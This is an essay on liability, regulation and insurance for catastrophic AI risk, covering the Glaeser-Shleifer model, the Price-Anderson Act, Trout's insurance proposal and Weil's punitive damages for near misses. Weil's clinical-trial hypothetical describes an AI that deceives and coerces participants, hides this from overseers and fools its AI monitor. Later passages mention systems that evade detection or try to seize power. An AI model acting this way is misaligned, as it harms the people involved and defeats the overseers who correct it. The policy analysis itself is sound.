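Suppose that precautions cost an AI developer $1 billion a year and cut its yearly chance of causing a catastrophe from 1% to 0.2%. A regulator that catches carelessness half the time needs a $2 billion fine to make the precautions worth taking. A court that acts only after a catastrophe needs a penalty of $100 billion under negligence or $125 billion under strict liability. If both probabilities of catastrophe were a hundred times smaller, the court would need at least $10 trillion, while the regulator would still need $2 billion. If the developer could escape any penalty by spending $10 billion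 on lawyers and political influence, the courts would not deter it in either case, but the regulator's fine still would.

In the model, strict liability is the best institution when nobody can subvert it, but the first to fail when people can. Raising the penalty does not help. The economist Gary Becker had suggested that a state could save on policing by catching few offenders and punishing them very harshly. Glaeser and Shleifer reply that offenders would spend enormous sums to escape such punishments, and might well succeed.

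Subversion also costs large firms less per unit of scale. A firm of scale 20 that spends $100 on subversion pays $5 per unit, while a firm of scale 100 that spends the same amount pays $1. This gives firms a reason to grow or merge even if doing so makes them no more productive.

### When doing nothing is best

If firms can subvert every institution, the best policy in the model is to have no rules. The accidents happen either way, and without rules firms don't waste money on evading regulation. Glaeser and Shleifer apply this to countries with weak governments. Under pressure from Western donors, Russia set up an anti-monopoly commission in 1992. The commission could not stand up to large enterprises, so it made lists of small firms such as bakeries, which often had to pay bribes to be removed.

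This conclusion is uncomfortable when the harm could be catastrophic, because the firms too powerful to control may also be the most dangerous. But X is fixed in the model, and Glaeser and Shleifer admit that laws can change it. They interpret many reforms of the Progressive Era, in the early twentieth century, as attempts to raise X. Civil service reform reduced the influence of party machines on officials, and recall elections let voters remove corrupt judges. Keeping accident investigators separate from regulators might have a similar effect.

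Higher stakes justify spending more on such reforms. In the example, a firm of scale 60 escapes regulation because the necessary fine is $120 and X is only $100. If precautions work for this firm, they reduce expected harm by 4.8 times D and cost $60. Raising X by $20 is therefore worth up to $420 when D is $100 and up to $47,940 when D is $10,000.

Governments can also reduce S. Woodrow Wilson, president from 1913 to 1921, wanted to break up monopolies instead of regulating them, and Glaeser and Shleifer see this partly as a way to protect justice. Splitting the firm of scale 60 into two equal firms would bring both within the regulator's reach, as long as they did not act together.

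A ban is usually harder to enforce than a safety rule. The model does not include bans, but a firm that obeys one gives up all its profit from the activity, so that profit takes the place of C. If the activity earns $10 per unit of scale and the regulator catches half of the violators, a ban works only up to a scale of 5, compared with 50 for the safety rule. Even if the regulator caught every violator, the limit would be 10. A ban therefore works only if X is very high or the activity is still small.

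### How the new agencies performed

Coal mining is a hard test of the theory because mine operators were powerful and states began to regulate them early, starting with Pennsylvania in 1869. Fishback compared 23 coal states from 1902 to 1930. An increase of about 36 workers in a state's average mine size was associated with a drop of 64 cents per worker in its inspection budget, in 1967 dollars. Most states had spent less than $2 per worker in 1902. States with larger mines may also have had fewer safety rules, but the statistical evidence for that is weak.

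The operators also influenced the inspectors and the courts. In 1908, they arranged for a mine owner to become West Virginia's chief mine inspector. Prosecutors in the state brought 163 cases for safety violations in 1910, and 159 of them were against miners. Inspectors could not impose fines themselves, and they apparently stopped prosecuting managers when it became clear that local courts would not convict. Glaeser and Shleifer had expected courts to be harder to subvert when an agency brings the case. In West Virginia, however, the same firms could subvert both the courts and the agency, so having both added little protection.

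Firms that cannot avoid a fine can still try to reduce p, the chance of being caught. If cuts to inspection lower p from 0.5 to 0.05 in the example, regulation works only up to a scale of 5 and becomes the weakest of the three institutions. New York City had a similar problem in 1911, when a fire at the Triangle Shirtwaist factory killed 146 garment workers. Many workers reported that a door to the stairs was locked that day, against the rules. The city's building department had 47 inspectors for 50,000 buildings. The state passed new fire rules afterwards, but according to a 1916 newspaper editorial, there were 3,711 violations of the stairway rules, 246 owners who had complied and two prosecutions.

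Studies found lower accident rates in mines when inspection budgets were larger, which suggests that the spending helped, but studies of factories found no clear effect.

Workers' compensation had better results, at least for victims' families. *The Economic Impact of the Switch to Workers' Compensation* (Fishback and Kantor, 2000) reports that 43 states adopted it between 1911 and 1921. Employers had to pay up to about two-thirds of the wages lost to workplace injuries, regardless of who was at fault. By 1915, 2.9% of bereaved families in Ohio and 9.4% in Connecticut received nothing. Fatal accidents fell in manufacturing but rose in coal mining, perhaps because they were more expensive to prevent there.

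Workers' compensation was a form of strict liability, the institution that would be expected to fail first. It survived partly because the payments were modest and predictable, so employers had less reason to fight each one. Employers even supported the reform, and *The Adoption of Workers' Compensation in the United States 1900-1930* finds that they, workers and insurers all expected to gain from it. A rare catastrophe would not produce a steady flow of small claims like these.

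Glaeser and Shleifer also concede that the turn to regulation came years, possibly decades, after the growth of firms had justified it. They suggest that politicians acted only after enough voters had suffered. If the first disaster were irreversible, a society would have to act before it happened.

### The dispute over capture

The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often want regulation and use it to raise prices or keep out competitors. An agency captured in this way may enforce its rules strictly, but against the wrong firms. Fishback found that states with larger factories adopted factory safety laws earlier. His evidence fits the explanation that reformers imposed these laws on big manufacturers, but it also fits the explanation that the manufacturers wanted the laws in order to raise their smaller rivals' costs.

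*Law and the Social Control of American Capitalism*, by Novak, points out that the theory of capture has had supporters on both the left and the right. Glaeser and Shleifer argue that the theory does not fit the Progressive Era, because industry and corrupt politicians fiercely opposed the new regulations. The early history of the Interstate Commerce Commission, the first federal railroad regulator, gives them some support, because the commission's main problem at first was a lack of power. According to the Cato Institute (2015), the law of 1887 did not let the commission set railroad rates, and federal courts blocked its attempts to do so.

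Shleifer was later more cautious about regulators. In *Efficient Regulation* (2010), he accepts that they might be much more prone to industry capture than judges, because judges lack long-term relationships with firms. He bases the case for regulation on the failures of courts, which can be slow, unpredictable and biased.

Other economists deny that either institution is better in general, since judges and officials can both be biased, badly informed or open to pressure. They think it matters more whether power is centralised and whether rival groups can contest decisions. Glaeser and Shleifer's formulas support this objection. Glaeser and Shleifer assume that subverting a regulator costs as much as subverting a court. If it cost $15 to subvert the regulator in the example and $100 to subvert the court, regulation would work only up to a scale of 7.5, slightly below the limit for strict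 liability. A government choosing between them would need to estimate the cost of subverting its own courts and agencies.

Some evidence suggests that regulation can work where courts are vulnerable. *Securing Property Rights* (Behrer, Glaeser and colleagues, 2021) models a polluter that harms many property owners and may subvert justice. It also examines American water quality before and after the federal Clean Water Act, and finds that the effects of regulation fit several of the model's predictions.

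Wansley (2019), in *Virtuous Capture*, suggests using interest groups to protect regulation. When powerful firms block a justified rule, a legislature can first create or strengthen groups that would profit from the rule, which will then lobby for it. In AI governance, safety auditors and insurers might play this role if strict enforcement brought them business, although auditors who depended on developers for fees would also have a reason to be lenient.

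## Nuclear power and the Price-Anderson Act

A reactor accident can do more damage than any power company could pay for. Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957, when the US nuclear industry was just beginning, to address this version of the judgment-proof problem. The Act caps what the industry can owe for an accident and requires reactor owners to buy insurance. Since 1975 it has also required all of them to contribute if one has a serious accident. The public bears any loss above the cap. Some researchers want a similar arrangement for AI.

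### Why insurers would not cover reactors

In 1954, Congress allowed private companies to possess and use nuclear fuel, but they could not get enough insurance. *The Price-Anderson Act* (Arceneaux, Archibald et al., 2021), a report for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), gives three reasons. One accident could cause an enormous loss, insurers had no record from which to predict how often that would happen, and there were very few reactors to spread the risk over. Private insurers would offer at most $60 million in coverage.

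Power companies and equipment suppliers said they would probably stay out of the nuclear industry unless the law limited their liability. *Senate Report 109-99* gives the same reason for the Act, stating that the risk of "extraordinary liability" would have made insurance too expensive and held back nuclear power.

Congress may not have been right to step in. The companies' refusal in 1957 to build reactors if they had to bear the whole risk could mean that the reactors were not worth building. But a company may also turn down a worthwhile project because one unlikely accident would bankrupt it, a problem that insurance normally solves.

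### Who pays, and in what order

The Act makes the reactor's owner responsible for paying the public, even if a supplier caused the accident, so victims do not have to work out whom to sue. Since 1966, owners have also had to give up most of their legal defences after a severe release of radiation, which comes close to strict liability. Victims then need to prove only their injury, the size of their loss and that the radiation caused it.

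Compensation under the Price-Anderson Act comes in layers. The current amounts are from the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) and the NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*.

| Layer | 1957 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Private insurance | $60 million | $500 million per site |
| Charge on all owners of large reactors | None | About $15 billion (up to $158 million for each of 95 reactors) |
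| Surcharge if that is not enough | None | About $750 million ($7.9 million per reactor) |
| Federal government | $500 million | Nothing guaranteed |
| Cap on liability | $560 million | About $16.3 billion |

Congress introduced the shared charge in 1975, at up to $5 million per reactor, and the government's share shrank as more reactors opened. When the NRC licensed the 80th large reactor in November 1982, the charge could raise $400 million and private insurance covered another $160 million, so the government's $500 million was no longer needed. Congress raised the charge to $63 million per reactor in 1988 and later to $95.8 million, and the NRC now adjusts it for inflation. Private insurance coverage rose from $450 million to $500 million at the start of 2024, according to the American Nuclear Society. Congress renewed the Act that year for 40 years, until December 31, 2065.

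If an accident costs more than the cap, Congress has to decide whether to pay the rest. The Act sets out a procedure for this but does not specify where the money would come from.

Almost all the growth in the total has come from reactor owners. Trout points out that private insurers offer little more, after inflation, than they did in 1957. The owners would pay their $15 billion only after an accident, at no more than $24.7 million per reactor per year, so collecting the full amount would take more than six years. Arceneaux and colleagues estimate that the companies they examined could afford between $20 million and $50 million per reactor per year. Above that, some owners might be unable to pay, so a tenfold increase in the charge would take decades to collect. An accident might also lead regulators to shut similar reactors, which would cut the owners' income when their payments were due.

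### Three Mile Island and Fukushima

The Act's largest test came in 1979, when a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. When the governor recommended that pregnant women and families with young children leave the area, insurers were ready to help them. Adjusters advanced money for living expenses and asked people to return what they did not use, and some families did. Insurers also reimbursed more than 600 people and families for lost wages, and later settled a class action over economic losses.

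The last lawsuit over the Three Mile Island accident ended in 2003. Insurers had paid about $71 million, with $42 million going to compensation and $29 million to expenses. This was well within the first layer of coverage, so other reactor owners paid nothing. The accident had no detectable health effects, so it shows that the Act can deliver modest sums quickly, but not how well it would work in a catastrophe.

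One such catastrophe occurred in 2011, when an earthquake and tsunami caused three reactors at Japan's Fukushima plant to release radiation. The Congressional Research Service cites media reports that damages to the public exceeded $90 billion, while Arceneaux and colleagues put the total damage at more than $200 billion. Under American law, the liability limit for a similar accident at three reactors would be $47.8 billion.

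Japanese law set no limit on liability, so in principle the operator, Tokyo Electric Power Company, owed all the damages from the Fukushima accident. It could not pay them, and the government had to support it. Removing a liability cap does not give a company more money to pay victims, so when damages exceed what the company and its insurers have, either taxpayers cover the rest or victims go uncompensated.

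Unlimited liability should have given the operator of Fukushima more reason to prevent an accident, since one could bankrupt it. The accident happened anyway, but we can't tell from one accident how many others the threat of liability prevented.

A less severe accident could also exceed the American cap. Reactor owners have to estimate the cost of severe accidents when they apply to renew their licences. Arceneaux and colleagues collected the worst cases from several of these studies, in which the damage outside the plant ranged from about $6 billion to $56.8 billion.

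### What the Act does to incentives

The Act raises more money for victims, but it also reduces what a careless owner can lose. Suppose a company with one reactor and $5 billion in assets has an accident that does $56.8 billion of damage. Without the Act or insurance, the company would lose everything and its victims would share $5 billion. Under the Act, the victims would share $16.3 billion, but the company would owe only $165.9 million beyond its insurance, the same amount that a blameless company with one reactor would owe.

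The company would still lose its reactor, which may matter more to it than the damages. Cleaning up Three Mile Island cost about $973 million, nearly 14 times what insurers paid in claims and legal costs. Insurers also paid the plant's operator $300 million for damage to its property, according to ProgramBusiness' *III Insurance for Nuclear Accidents*. An AI developer whose model helped someone release a pathogen might lose no equipment, so it would lack a reactor owner's incentive to be careful in order to protect its own property.

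Critics call the cap a subsidy, because owners do not pay for insurance against the worst accidents. Supporters reply that the Act has cost taxpayers very little. Both can be right, since free insurance is valuable even in years when nobody makes a claim. The size of the subsidy depends on how likely a severe accident is. In the $56.8 billion accident, $40.5 billion of the damage is above the cap. If a reactor has a one in 100,000 chance of such an accident each year, the public bears an expected loss of $405,000 per reactor per year. If the chance is one in 10,000, the expected loss is about $4 million, compared with the $1.1 million that a site with one reactor pays on average for its private insurance each year. The public would bear some of this loss even without the cap, because many owners would go bankrupt before paying in full.

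Congress addressed incentives more directly for contractors that run the Department of Energy's nuclear facilities. The government pays all the damages if a contractor causes an accident, but it can fine contractors for breaking safety rules and bring criminal charges against employees and directors who knowingly break them.

Insurers help oversee safety at commercial reactors. American Nuclear Insurers, a pool of insurance companies, sells each site a policy with a lifetime limit of $500 million. It is the only seller, so a power company cannot switch to a more lenient rival, as customers of cyber insurers could. Trout reports that the pool employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants and charges more for those that do badly. Its ratings tend to agree with those of the NRC and the industry's safety body.

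There is also some evidence that the insurers judged the risk well. A 1981 study inferred from their premiums that they expected serious damage to a reactor core about once in 400 years of reactor operation. The leading government study had estimated once in 20,000 years. A 1992 review of accidents and near misses found the insurers' figure more accurate. Skill may not entirely explain this, because insurers usually charge extra when they are uncertain, which makes the implied risk look higher.

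However, the insurers' losses are capped, so a $50 billion accident costs them no more than a $500 million one. This gives them little reason to pay for precautions that only make a very bad accident less bad, though many precautions help prevent smaller accidents too.

Reactor owners also watch each other, because an accident at one plant could cost all of them money and turn the public against nuclear power. They set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and shares good practice. When one power company ignored the institute's warnings, the institute sent those warnings to the company's board and the NRC. The company's chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs.

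The shared charge probably explains only part of this cooperation. No accident has ever triggered it, and owners also feared stricter regulation. But the charge might matter more in an industry with fewer firms. After a $10 billion nuclear accident, an owner with one reactor would pay about 1% of the damages, whether or not the accident was its fault. If five AI developers shared such a charge equally, each would pay about 20%, so each would have a much stronger reason to care about the others' safety. Each would also need far more money, since raising $200 billion from five companies would take $40 billion from each.

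### Trout's plan for AI

*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) proposes a version of the nuclear system for developers of frontier AI. It would apply to "Critical AI Occurrences", meaning events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. A law might define them by the amount of damage, the type of technical failure, the type of threat (such as a biological weapon) or the target (such as a power grid).

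Developers' liability for these events would have three features:

- It would be strict, so victims would not have to prove that the developer was careless.
- It would be exclusive, so the developer alone would be liable, and not the businesses that used its model.
- It would be limited by a cap, which Trout would set well above what developers could pay by themselves.

Developers would also have to buy insurance. One of Trout's reasons is a form of the winner's curse, in which the highest bidder at an auction tends to be the one who most overestimated the prize. Similarly, the AI developers that most underestimate the dangers may move fastest and so become the most successful. An insurer would charge them a set premium each year for a risk they might otherwise dismiss. The government would deal with losses too large to insure.

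The cap is the most questionable part. Trout argues that raising it far above, say, $200 billion would make developers do less without making them more careful. But doing less may be the right response, because by Shavell's analysis, a company that does not bear the full risk of an activity does too much of it, even if it takes every reasonable precaution. With a $200 billion cap, a developer would pay for at most 2% of the damage from a $10 trillion disaster.

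A law of this kind also needs a threshold to determine which firms it covers, and the nuclear threshold has produced odd results. Reactors that generate less than 100 megawatts do not contribute to the shared charge, and their liability is limited to $560 million. In 2025, the NRC was reviewing a design for a plant with up to six reactors of 77 megawatts each. Under the rules at the time, one policy of at most $74 million would cover all six reactors, which together would generate 462 megawatts. If an AI law based its threshold on the computing power used for each model, developers could build several models just below it.

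### When insurers reduce harm

In a 2025 paper, Trout argues that insurance can make AI safer only if something is already making firms careless and the insurer has both the means and a reason to correct it.

Inability to pay is usually cited as meeting the first condition, but Trout concluded from his $20 billion test that it was not the AI industry's main problem. He did not expect the heads of OpenAI or xAI to behave much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash.

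Besides racing for market share, AI developers may underinvest in safety research because it is expensive and also benefits their competitors. An "AI Three Mile Island" at one company could damage the whole industry's reputation, but no company has enough reason to protect the others. An insurer that covered the whole industry could pay for research and set common standards, because it would benefit from every accident it prevented.

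As for the second condition, people in the industry told Trout that insurers give disproportionate attention to policies above about $100 million. The liability rule also matters. Under negligence, but not under strict liability, an insurer can save money by helping its customers avoid blame instead of accidents. Courts often judge reasonable care by what the rest of the industry does, so a single insurer might even prefer the industry's standards to stay low.

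Studies of pollution insurance broadly support Trout. Insurance against small, frequent pollution sometimes led to more of it, but insurance against large accidents such as oil spills and storage tank leaks seems to have reduced them.

Terrorism is the main counterexample. Before September 11, 2001, American insurers usually included it in ordinary business policies at no extra charge. The attacks cost them $32.5 billion, and many then refused to cover terrorism or raised their prices sharply. At O'Hare Airport in Chicago, the price of each dollar of coverage rose more than 275-fold. Trout concludes that insurers are fairly good at pricing dangers they have thought of but very bad at pricing others. AI catastrophes probably include both kinds.

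Trout would therefore require a few leading developers to carry perhaps $2 billion of cover or more each. He would not let them use captives, which are insurance companies owned by the firm they insure, because a captive would share its owner's optimism. Insurers told him they might charge annual premiums of 6% to 10% for a few hundred million dollars of cover, and he expects that the market by itself would stop supplying cover well before $2 billion. At those rates, $2 billion of cover would cost a developer $120 million to $200 million a year.

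The government would encourage developers to form a mutual insurer so that the insurance requirement doesn't accidentally ban frontier AI. If they failed, it could force insurance companies to create a pool like the nuclear one. But $2 billion of coverage would pay for only 0.2% of a trillion-dollar disaster, so the case for the requirement depends almost entirely on whether the insurer would make developers safer.

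That is uncertain, because nobody yet has a reliable way to measure how dangerous an AI model is. Trout concedes that insurers would find it hard to tell safer developers from more dangerous ones. He thinks even crude premiums, based on a company's size and type of business, would discourage some risky activity. But such premiums would not reward a developer for being safer than its rivals, which is much of the nuclear system's appeal.

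### What nuclear regulators knew

The lawyer Gabriel Weil makes a broader objection in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024). He argues that the Price-Anderson Act could cap liability safely because regulators knew how to make reactors safe. Nobody knows how to do this for highly capable AI systems. According to Weil, the only rule that could guarantee their safety is a worldwide ban on models above some level of capability. He therefore wants developers or their insurers to bear the risk of the worst outcomes, so that they have enough reason to look for new ways to prevent them.

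This is a strong argument against copying the cap while regulators know so little about AI. It is less convincing as a contrast between the two industries at the same age. In 1957, insurers had almost no data on reactors, and the NRC and the industry learned much of what they know from later experience, including the accidents at Three Mile Island and Fukushima. Trout compares AI with nuclear power when it was new, while Weil compares it with nuclear power today. But the nuclear industry had the chance to learn because its first serious American accident did little harm to the public, and AI developers cannot count on their first serious accident being as mild.

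Weil also thinks that nuclear regulation, which became stricter after 1974, has almost stopped the industry from growing. He notes that nuclear power has been much safer than coal or gas. If both points are right, regulators avoided missing dangers partly by raising a very harmful false alarm, since some of the plants that companies did not build would have replaced more dangerous ones.

Weil and Trout both favour strict liability. Weil also supports compulsory insurance, and would require more coverage for models with more dangerous capabilities. They disagree mainly about the cap on liability. Fukushima is a problem for Weil, because unlimited liability adds no deterrence once the damages would bankrupt the company. He proposes making developers pay for near misses, while they still have the money.

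### Insurers' retreat from AI

Insurers were becoming less willing to cover ordinary AI accidents while researchers debated how to make them cover AI catastrophes. In 2025, brokers still expected existing policies to pay for most AI losses that had occurred, such as those from chatbots' false statements or copyright breaches. Few of these policies mentioned AI, but Trout found that insurers had begun to exclude it explicitly. Late that year, Verisk, a company that drafts standard insurance policies, was preparing exclusions for generative AI.

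In September 2026, CSIS warned that insurers' retreat from AI could slow innovation and adoption. It proposed four policy measures to build a market for AI insurance, which it hoped would speed up adoption.

The new exclusions make little difference to the largest risks, because insurance never covered most of them. Business policies almost always exclude warlike acts, radiation and failures of critical infrastructure, and they limit the payment for any single claim. Exclusions are not always a bad sign. Every property and liability policy in the United States excludes nuclear accidents, because the Price-Anderson Act provides separate cover. For AI, insurers are adding exclusions before anyone has created separate cover.

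## Weil's proposal to make AI developers pay for near misses

Under the Price-Anderson Act, the public bears any loss above the liability cap. Gabriel Weil wants AI developers to bear the risk of even the largest losses. Because no court could make them pay in full after such a loss, he would charge them earlier, when an AI system does limited harm in a way that could easily have become a catastrophe. The developer would then pay for the injuries and also for the risk it took.

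### Damages that nobody can collect

In AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, a 2024 podcast interview, Weil lists three kinds of harm for which courts cannot collect damages: human extinction, a disaster that leaves no functioning courts, and any loss greater than a company and its insurers can pay. He puts the largest existing insurance policies at around $10 billion, half of Trout's figure. Weil would start with a low estimate of what is insurable and let a company raise it by showing that it could buy more cover.

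Other proposals would hold developers liable only after a catastrophe. Tsalidis (2026), in *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm*, calls for strict liability in that case. Such a rule would not solve the judgment-proof problem.

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk*, a Berkman Klein Center talk at Harvard, Weil proposed strict liability, insurance requirements that rise with a model's dangerous capabilities, and punitive damages for uninsurable risks. Punitive damages are payments beyond the victim's actual loss, and American courts normally reserve them for malicious or reckless conduct.

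Under strict liability, victims would not have to identify a reasonable precaution that the developer failed to take. Weil thinks they could rarely do this, because nobody yet knows how to make advanced AI reliably safe. Courts also overlook some important choices in negligence cases. After a car accident, a court asks whether the driver was speeding, but not whether the trip was worth the risk. Similarly, a court probably would not ask whether a company should have built an AI system at all.

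American law already applies strict liability to "abnormally dangerous" activities. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil gives blasting with dynamite and keeping a pet tiger as examples. He believes courts could add training and deploying some AI systems to the list with little change to the doctrine, though he does not expect them to do so unprompted.

Under the insurance requirement, a regulator would estimate the most harm a model could do and require that much cover. A company could deploy the model only if an insurer sold it a policy it could afford, or if investors gave it enough capital to insure itself. The requirement would restrain companies whose leaders do not believe in catastrophic risk. But if the largest available policies cover around $10 billion, requiring cover for a trillion-dollar disaster would effectively ban almost every company from deploying such a model.

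### A clinical trial that goes wrong

Weil imagines an AI system that runs a clinical trial of a risky drug. It cannot recruit enough people honestly, so it deceives or coerces some participants. It hides this from its human overseers and fools a less capable AI system that monitors it. The drug makes 100 participants ill, and each suffers $100,000 of harm, so ordinary damages come to $10 million.

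The system wanted only to finish one trial. Had it been more ambitious, it might have hidden its behaviour until it could do much more damage, and the people who deployed it could not have been sure that it wouldn't. Suppose a jury finds that deploying it carried a 0.2% chance of an uninsurable catastrophe, with an average cost of $1 trillion. The expected uninsurable harm is

0.002 × $1 trillion = $2 billion

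The court would divide this among the 100 participants, so each would receive $20 million in addition to the $100,000.

A large AI company could afford a $2 billion award. Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle a copyright lawsuit, according to Tufts Now's *As AI use gives rise to major legal claims* (2026). But the award under Weil's proposal is proportional to the probability that the jury chooses.

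| Chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe | Total punitive damages | Per participant | Multiple of ordinary damages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001% | $1 million | $10,000 | 0.1 |
| 0.02% | $200 million | $2 million | 20 |
| 0.2% | $2 billion | $20 million | 200 |
| 2% | $20 billion | $200 million | 2,000 |

At a probability of 50%, the award would be $500 billion. Weil concedes that a court could not collect that much, so the developer would be judgment-proof even for the near miss.

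The participants in the example receive far more than they lost. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil (2024) suggests that legislatures could divert part of such awards into an AI safety fund. This would not weaken the deterrent, since the developer pays the same amount no matter who receives it.

### How common near misses must be

An award of $2 billion is correct only if the near miss was certain to happen. If the deployment had a 10% chance of producing it, the developer would expect to pay only $200 million for a risk that costs society $2 billion. The award would have to be $20 billion to make up the difference. Shavell's formula for victims who might not sue raises damages in the same way.

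Weil gives a general formula in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*. One plaintiff's punitive damages are

S = N × (CP/CT) × (EP/EA)

N is the expected uninsurable harm, CP is the plaintiff's ordinary damages, and CT is all the ordinary harm the system was expected to do. If the near miss was certain to happen, CT is $10 million and each participant receives a hundredth of N. If it had a 10% chance of happening, CT is $1 million and each receives a tenth of N, for a total of $20 billion. Weil is inconsistent about CT, however, because he also writes that estimating it means working out how much harm the system actually did, which would reduce the total to $2 billion.

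The formula can work only if the developer can pay. Let p be the chance of a catastrophe, L its cost, m the chance of a near miss and y the most that the developer could pay. The right award is pL/m, and the developer can pay it only if

m/p ≥ L/y

A developer that could pay $20 billion and might cause a $1 trillion disaster must therefore be at least 50 times as likely to have a near miss as a disaster. For a developer that could pay $500 billion, the ratio is 20 if the disaster would cost $10 trillion and 200 if it would cost $100 trillion. So the higher the stakes, the more common near misses have to be relative to disasters.

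In the last part of the formula, EP measures how much the uninsurable risk falls when the developer takes precautions against the plaintiff's kind of injury, and EA is the average across all injuries. If precautions that halve the injury also halve the uninsurable risk, EP is 1. If they reduce the uninsurable risk by only 10%, EP is 0.2.

Suppose the system in the trial was certain to do $10 million of harm by deceiving people and another $10 million by miscalculating doses. If EP is 1 for the deception and 0.2 for the miscalculation, the average is 0.6. The deceived participants would share about $1.67 billion, and those harmed by the wrong doses would share about $333 million. The developer would have more reason to correct the deception, the more alarming fault.

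This adjustment changes who receives the money but leaves the total at $2 billion. It cannot help if the cheapest precautions against every small harm do nothing about the large one. Weil accepts this as a condition of his proposal in the discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*. He says punitive damages should be available only to the extent that the most cost-effective precautions against the small harm also reduce the large risk. Training a system to be honest might meet this condition. Preventing it from recruiting patients probably would not, because it could still deceive people in other work.

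### Catastrophes without warning

A developer might also try to prevent near misses without lowering the chance of catastrophe. Suppose it cuts the probability of a near miss from 10% to 5%. The correct award doubles from $20 billion to $40 billion, so the developer still expects to pay $2 billion in punitive damages. But if it has only $20 billion, its expected payment falls to $1 billion. If it eliminates near misses altogether, it pays no punitive damages.

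Weil acknowledges this danger and responds by putting heavy weight on the elasticity term, so that a developer gains most by preventing the incidents most closely connected to catastrophe. That would guide a developer that expects some near misses to remain, but not one that can suppress them all.

Some dangerous systems may never produce a near miss. Daniel Filan, who interviewed Weil for AXRP, worried that a very capable system would either behave well or do terrible things and get away with them. Weil answered that such a system might have narrow goals and not care whether people caught it later, or might try to seize power and fail. Even if one system gave no warning, a slightly different one might, and a developer could not know in advance which it had built.

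Weil also points out that the threat can work even if no near miss happens, as long as developers expect that one would probably come before a catastrophe. He concedes that governments need other policies if developers are confident that none would. He sees no strong reason to expect this, but admits that he does not know how often small failures would precede large ones.

The proposal also works only if the near miss injured someone. If the police stop a terrorist who has used an AI model to design a pathogen, the model may have come close to causing a catastrophe, but nobody has an injury to sue over. A regulator could still fine the developer. The need for an injury matters most for misuse, where a plot may do either no harm or an enormous amount.

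### Estimating a disaster that did not happen

To estimate N, Weil suggests that experts list the ways a system could cause a catastrophe. For each one, they would test whether the system is capable of it and how likely the system would be to do it if capable. A 10% chance that the system is capable and a 2% chance that it would act if capable would give the 0.2% in the example. Adding up the results for the whole list gives a lower bound, because the experts will have missed some possibilities.

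The jury would have to use the probability of catastrophe a reasonable developer would have estimated at deployment. This is awkward because the near miss has since shown that the system was unsafe, and has also made a catastrophe less likely, since the company will probably withdraw it. Weil would let experts use the failure to decide which possibilities to study, but jurors should not treat it as something the developer already knew.

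Disagreement among experts would make the task harder. Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, cites a 2023 survey in which the median expert gave AI a 5% chance of causing an extinction-level event, while a tenth of respondents said 25% or more. Those figures are for AI in general, and a jury would need an estimate for a single system.

Weil replies that juries already set damages for pain and suffering after hearing from rival experts. He argues that individual awards can be inaccurate as long as they are about right on average. But this defence works only if the developer can pay the largest awards. Suppose that nine juries in ten would award $200 million and the tenth would award $18.2 billion. The average award is $2 billion, but a developer that could pay at most $5 billion would expect to lose only $680 million. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable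 Risks from AI*, adds that developers facing such erratic awards might find spending on good lawyers a more reliable investment than spending on safety.

The economist Robin Hanson had earlier suggested a fixed formula based on a checklist of dangerous features. The more of them a system displays, the higher the damages. Weil finds the checklist arbitrary, but he would welcome a simpler formula if it tracked the risk well. A legislature could then require juries to use it.

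Weil's best argument is that regulators face the same difficulty. They too must estimate the risk to decide how strict to be, and must do so before the system has failed. They also need to know which precautions to require. Shavell's model supports Weil on the first point. If the developer can pay, a jury that estimates the harm at a tenth of its true size does as much damage as a regulator that makes the same mistake.

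### Changing the law

The requirement of malice or recklessness would rule out punitive damages in most AI cases. The US Constitution's guarantee of due process also limits how far punitive damages can exceed ordinary damages, and in Weil's example they are 200 times as large. He regards this as the hardest part of his plan. Shavell and A. Mitchell Polinsky had argued that punitive damages should make up for the injurers who escape liability, whether or not anyone acted with malice, but courts did not adopt their approach.

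Weil therefore looks to legislatures. A state could drop the malice requirement by statute, which would also weaken the constitutional objection by giving companies clear notice. He admits that legislatures almost always limit liability when they reform it. He hopes politicians will become worried enough to consider banning advanced AI, because making developers pay for their risks would then seem moderate. But politicians may become that worried only after a serious accident.

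Weil would also change the law on deaths so that damages include the value of the life itself, which federal agencies put at about $10 million. In almost every American state, relatives can sue for what they lost when someone died, but nobody can recover the value of the victim's life to the victim. Taken literally, this rule would put the damages for a quick and painless human extinction at zero, because no relatives would be left, though Weil doubts that a court would go that far.

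Courts are also slow. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) point out in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* that a final judgment can take years or even decades, and that most cases settle before they create a precedent. Weil replies that developers respond to the damages they expect, so a legislature could influence them immediately by announcing the rules before any case arises. Such rules would establish who is liable for what, but developers would still have to guess the size of awards until juries had decided some cases.

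A foreign developer might ignore an American judgment. Weil proposes a treaty under which countries, especially the United States and China, would enforce each other's judgments, but he accepts that it may not be feasible. Even small cross-border cases are difficult. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) describes an Australian mayor who considered suing OpenAI because ChatGPT had falsely linked him to a bribery scandal. The claim did not go ahead, but it raised the questions of which country's courts should hear it and whose law they should apply.

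Governments also pose a problem for liability. If a government took over its country's AI companies, it might refuse to let people sue it, and taxpayers would pay any damages anyway. Holding a developer liable would do little good if another government's hackers stole a dangerous model and no company could have kept them out. Weil would address the risk of theft with regulation and government help with security.

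### Should liability come first?

Van der Merwe and his co-authors think tort law, the law of civil wrongs such as negligence, should fill the gaps left by regulation. Tort law already applies to AI developers, even where no legislature has acted. In one example, a company testing a new model asks it to write a computer worm. The worm escapes and damages millions of machines, and the company may have to pay if it did not take reasonable precautions.

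They see advantages in keeping liability after AI is regulated. Courts can respond to dangers that regulators did not anticipate. An industry may find it harder to influence many courts than one agency. Liability also gives companies a reason to do more than the rules require.

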